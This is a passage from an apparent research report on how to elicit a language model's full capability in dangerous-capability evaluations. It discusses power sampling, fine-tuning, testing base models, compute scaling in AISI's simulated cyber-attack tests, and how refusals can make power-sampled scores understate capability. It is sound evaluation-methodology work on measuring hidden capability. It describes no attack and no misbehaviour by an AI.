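A flat curve isn't conclusive either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model may stop improving because it has reached its limit or because the test gives it no useful way to spend more compute. Power sampling on AIME is an example of the second case, since it used many extra tokens without a consistent gain, while GRPO training improved the same models.

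Developers already vary the budget in some dangerous-capability tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The research on coverage uses far more than five attempts, from 128 to 1,024.

METR and several developers also call for fine-tuning. METR's 2024 guidelines recommend at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, although METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses. In METR's compilation, Microsoft's framework includes fine-tuning a model on the capability under test, while OpenAI's gives it as an example of what to do when the company will release the weights. The compilation also quotes a promise of basic fine-tuning from an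 older version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since replaced that version with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The International Network's advice on elicitation focuses on prompts and settings and does not discuss fine-tuning.

None of these documents sets out a specific test for base models, but some developers test models that may not have been post-trained yet. Microsoft runs initial tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and uses the results to decide whether a deeper assessment is needed. Google DeepMind may run tests when a pretraining run ends. The passages METR quotes do not specify how the developers sample from these early models. Plain sampling at temperature 1 would be a poor choice for this screening, because a misleadingly low score could delay the deeper assessment. Microsoft's later round of tests could still catch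 the mistake.

Testing the base model can still be useful after fine-tuning, because training can make some solutions much rarer. This happened with one AIME problem in the retest of the ProRL model. Counting a task as solved if either the base model or the fine-tuned model solves it would give a better lower bound on capability than testing the fine-tuned model alone, provided the tester checks for lucky guesses.

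### From benchmarks to dangerous tasks

The power-sampling papers cited here cover mathematics, programming, science questions and everyday requests. None of them tests dangerous capabilities, so any conclusion about dangerous tasks is an inference.

The inference is strongest for short programming tasks, since some cybersecurity work consists of writing code that either runs or fails. In Zhou and colleagues' rerun, power sampling still did slightly better than low-temperature sampling on HumanEval. The inference is weaker for biology or chemistry questions, because the gain on GPQA disappeared in the same rerun. Long tasks that require many decisions may have more in common with AIME, where power sampling did not reliably help, but even AIME solutions are short compared with an agent's work over millions of tokens.

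AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives direct evidence that AI agents perform better in simulated cyber attacks with larger compute budgets. It tested seven models on two networks, and performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the compute, with no plateau in the range tested. The agents used the extra compute to work for longer. The result shows that a small budget can hide dangerous capability, but not that sharpening a base model would reveal it.

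Refusals could make power sampling understate a model's capability on dangerous requests. Suppose a model refuses 5 percent of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely answers. At α = 2, the power distribution refuses 73 percent of the time, and at α = 4, more than 99.9 percent. The score would fall even though the model's knowledge had not changed. Using a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI's framework specifies, avoids most of this problem. A base model may also refuse, so testers would need to check for refusals before taking a low power-sampled score as evidence of low capability.
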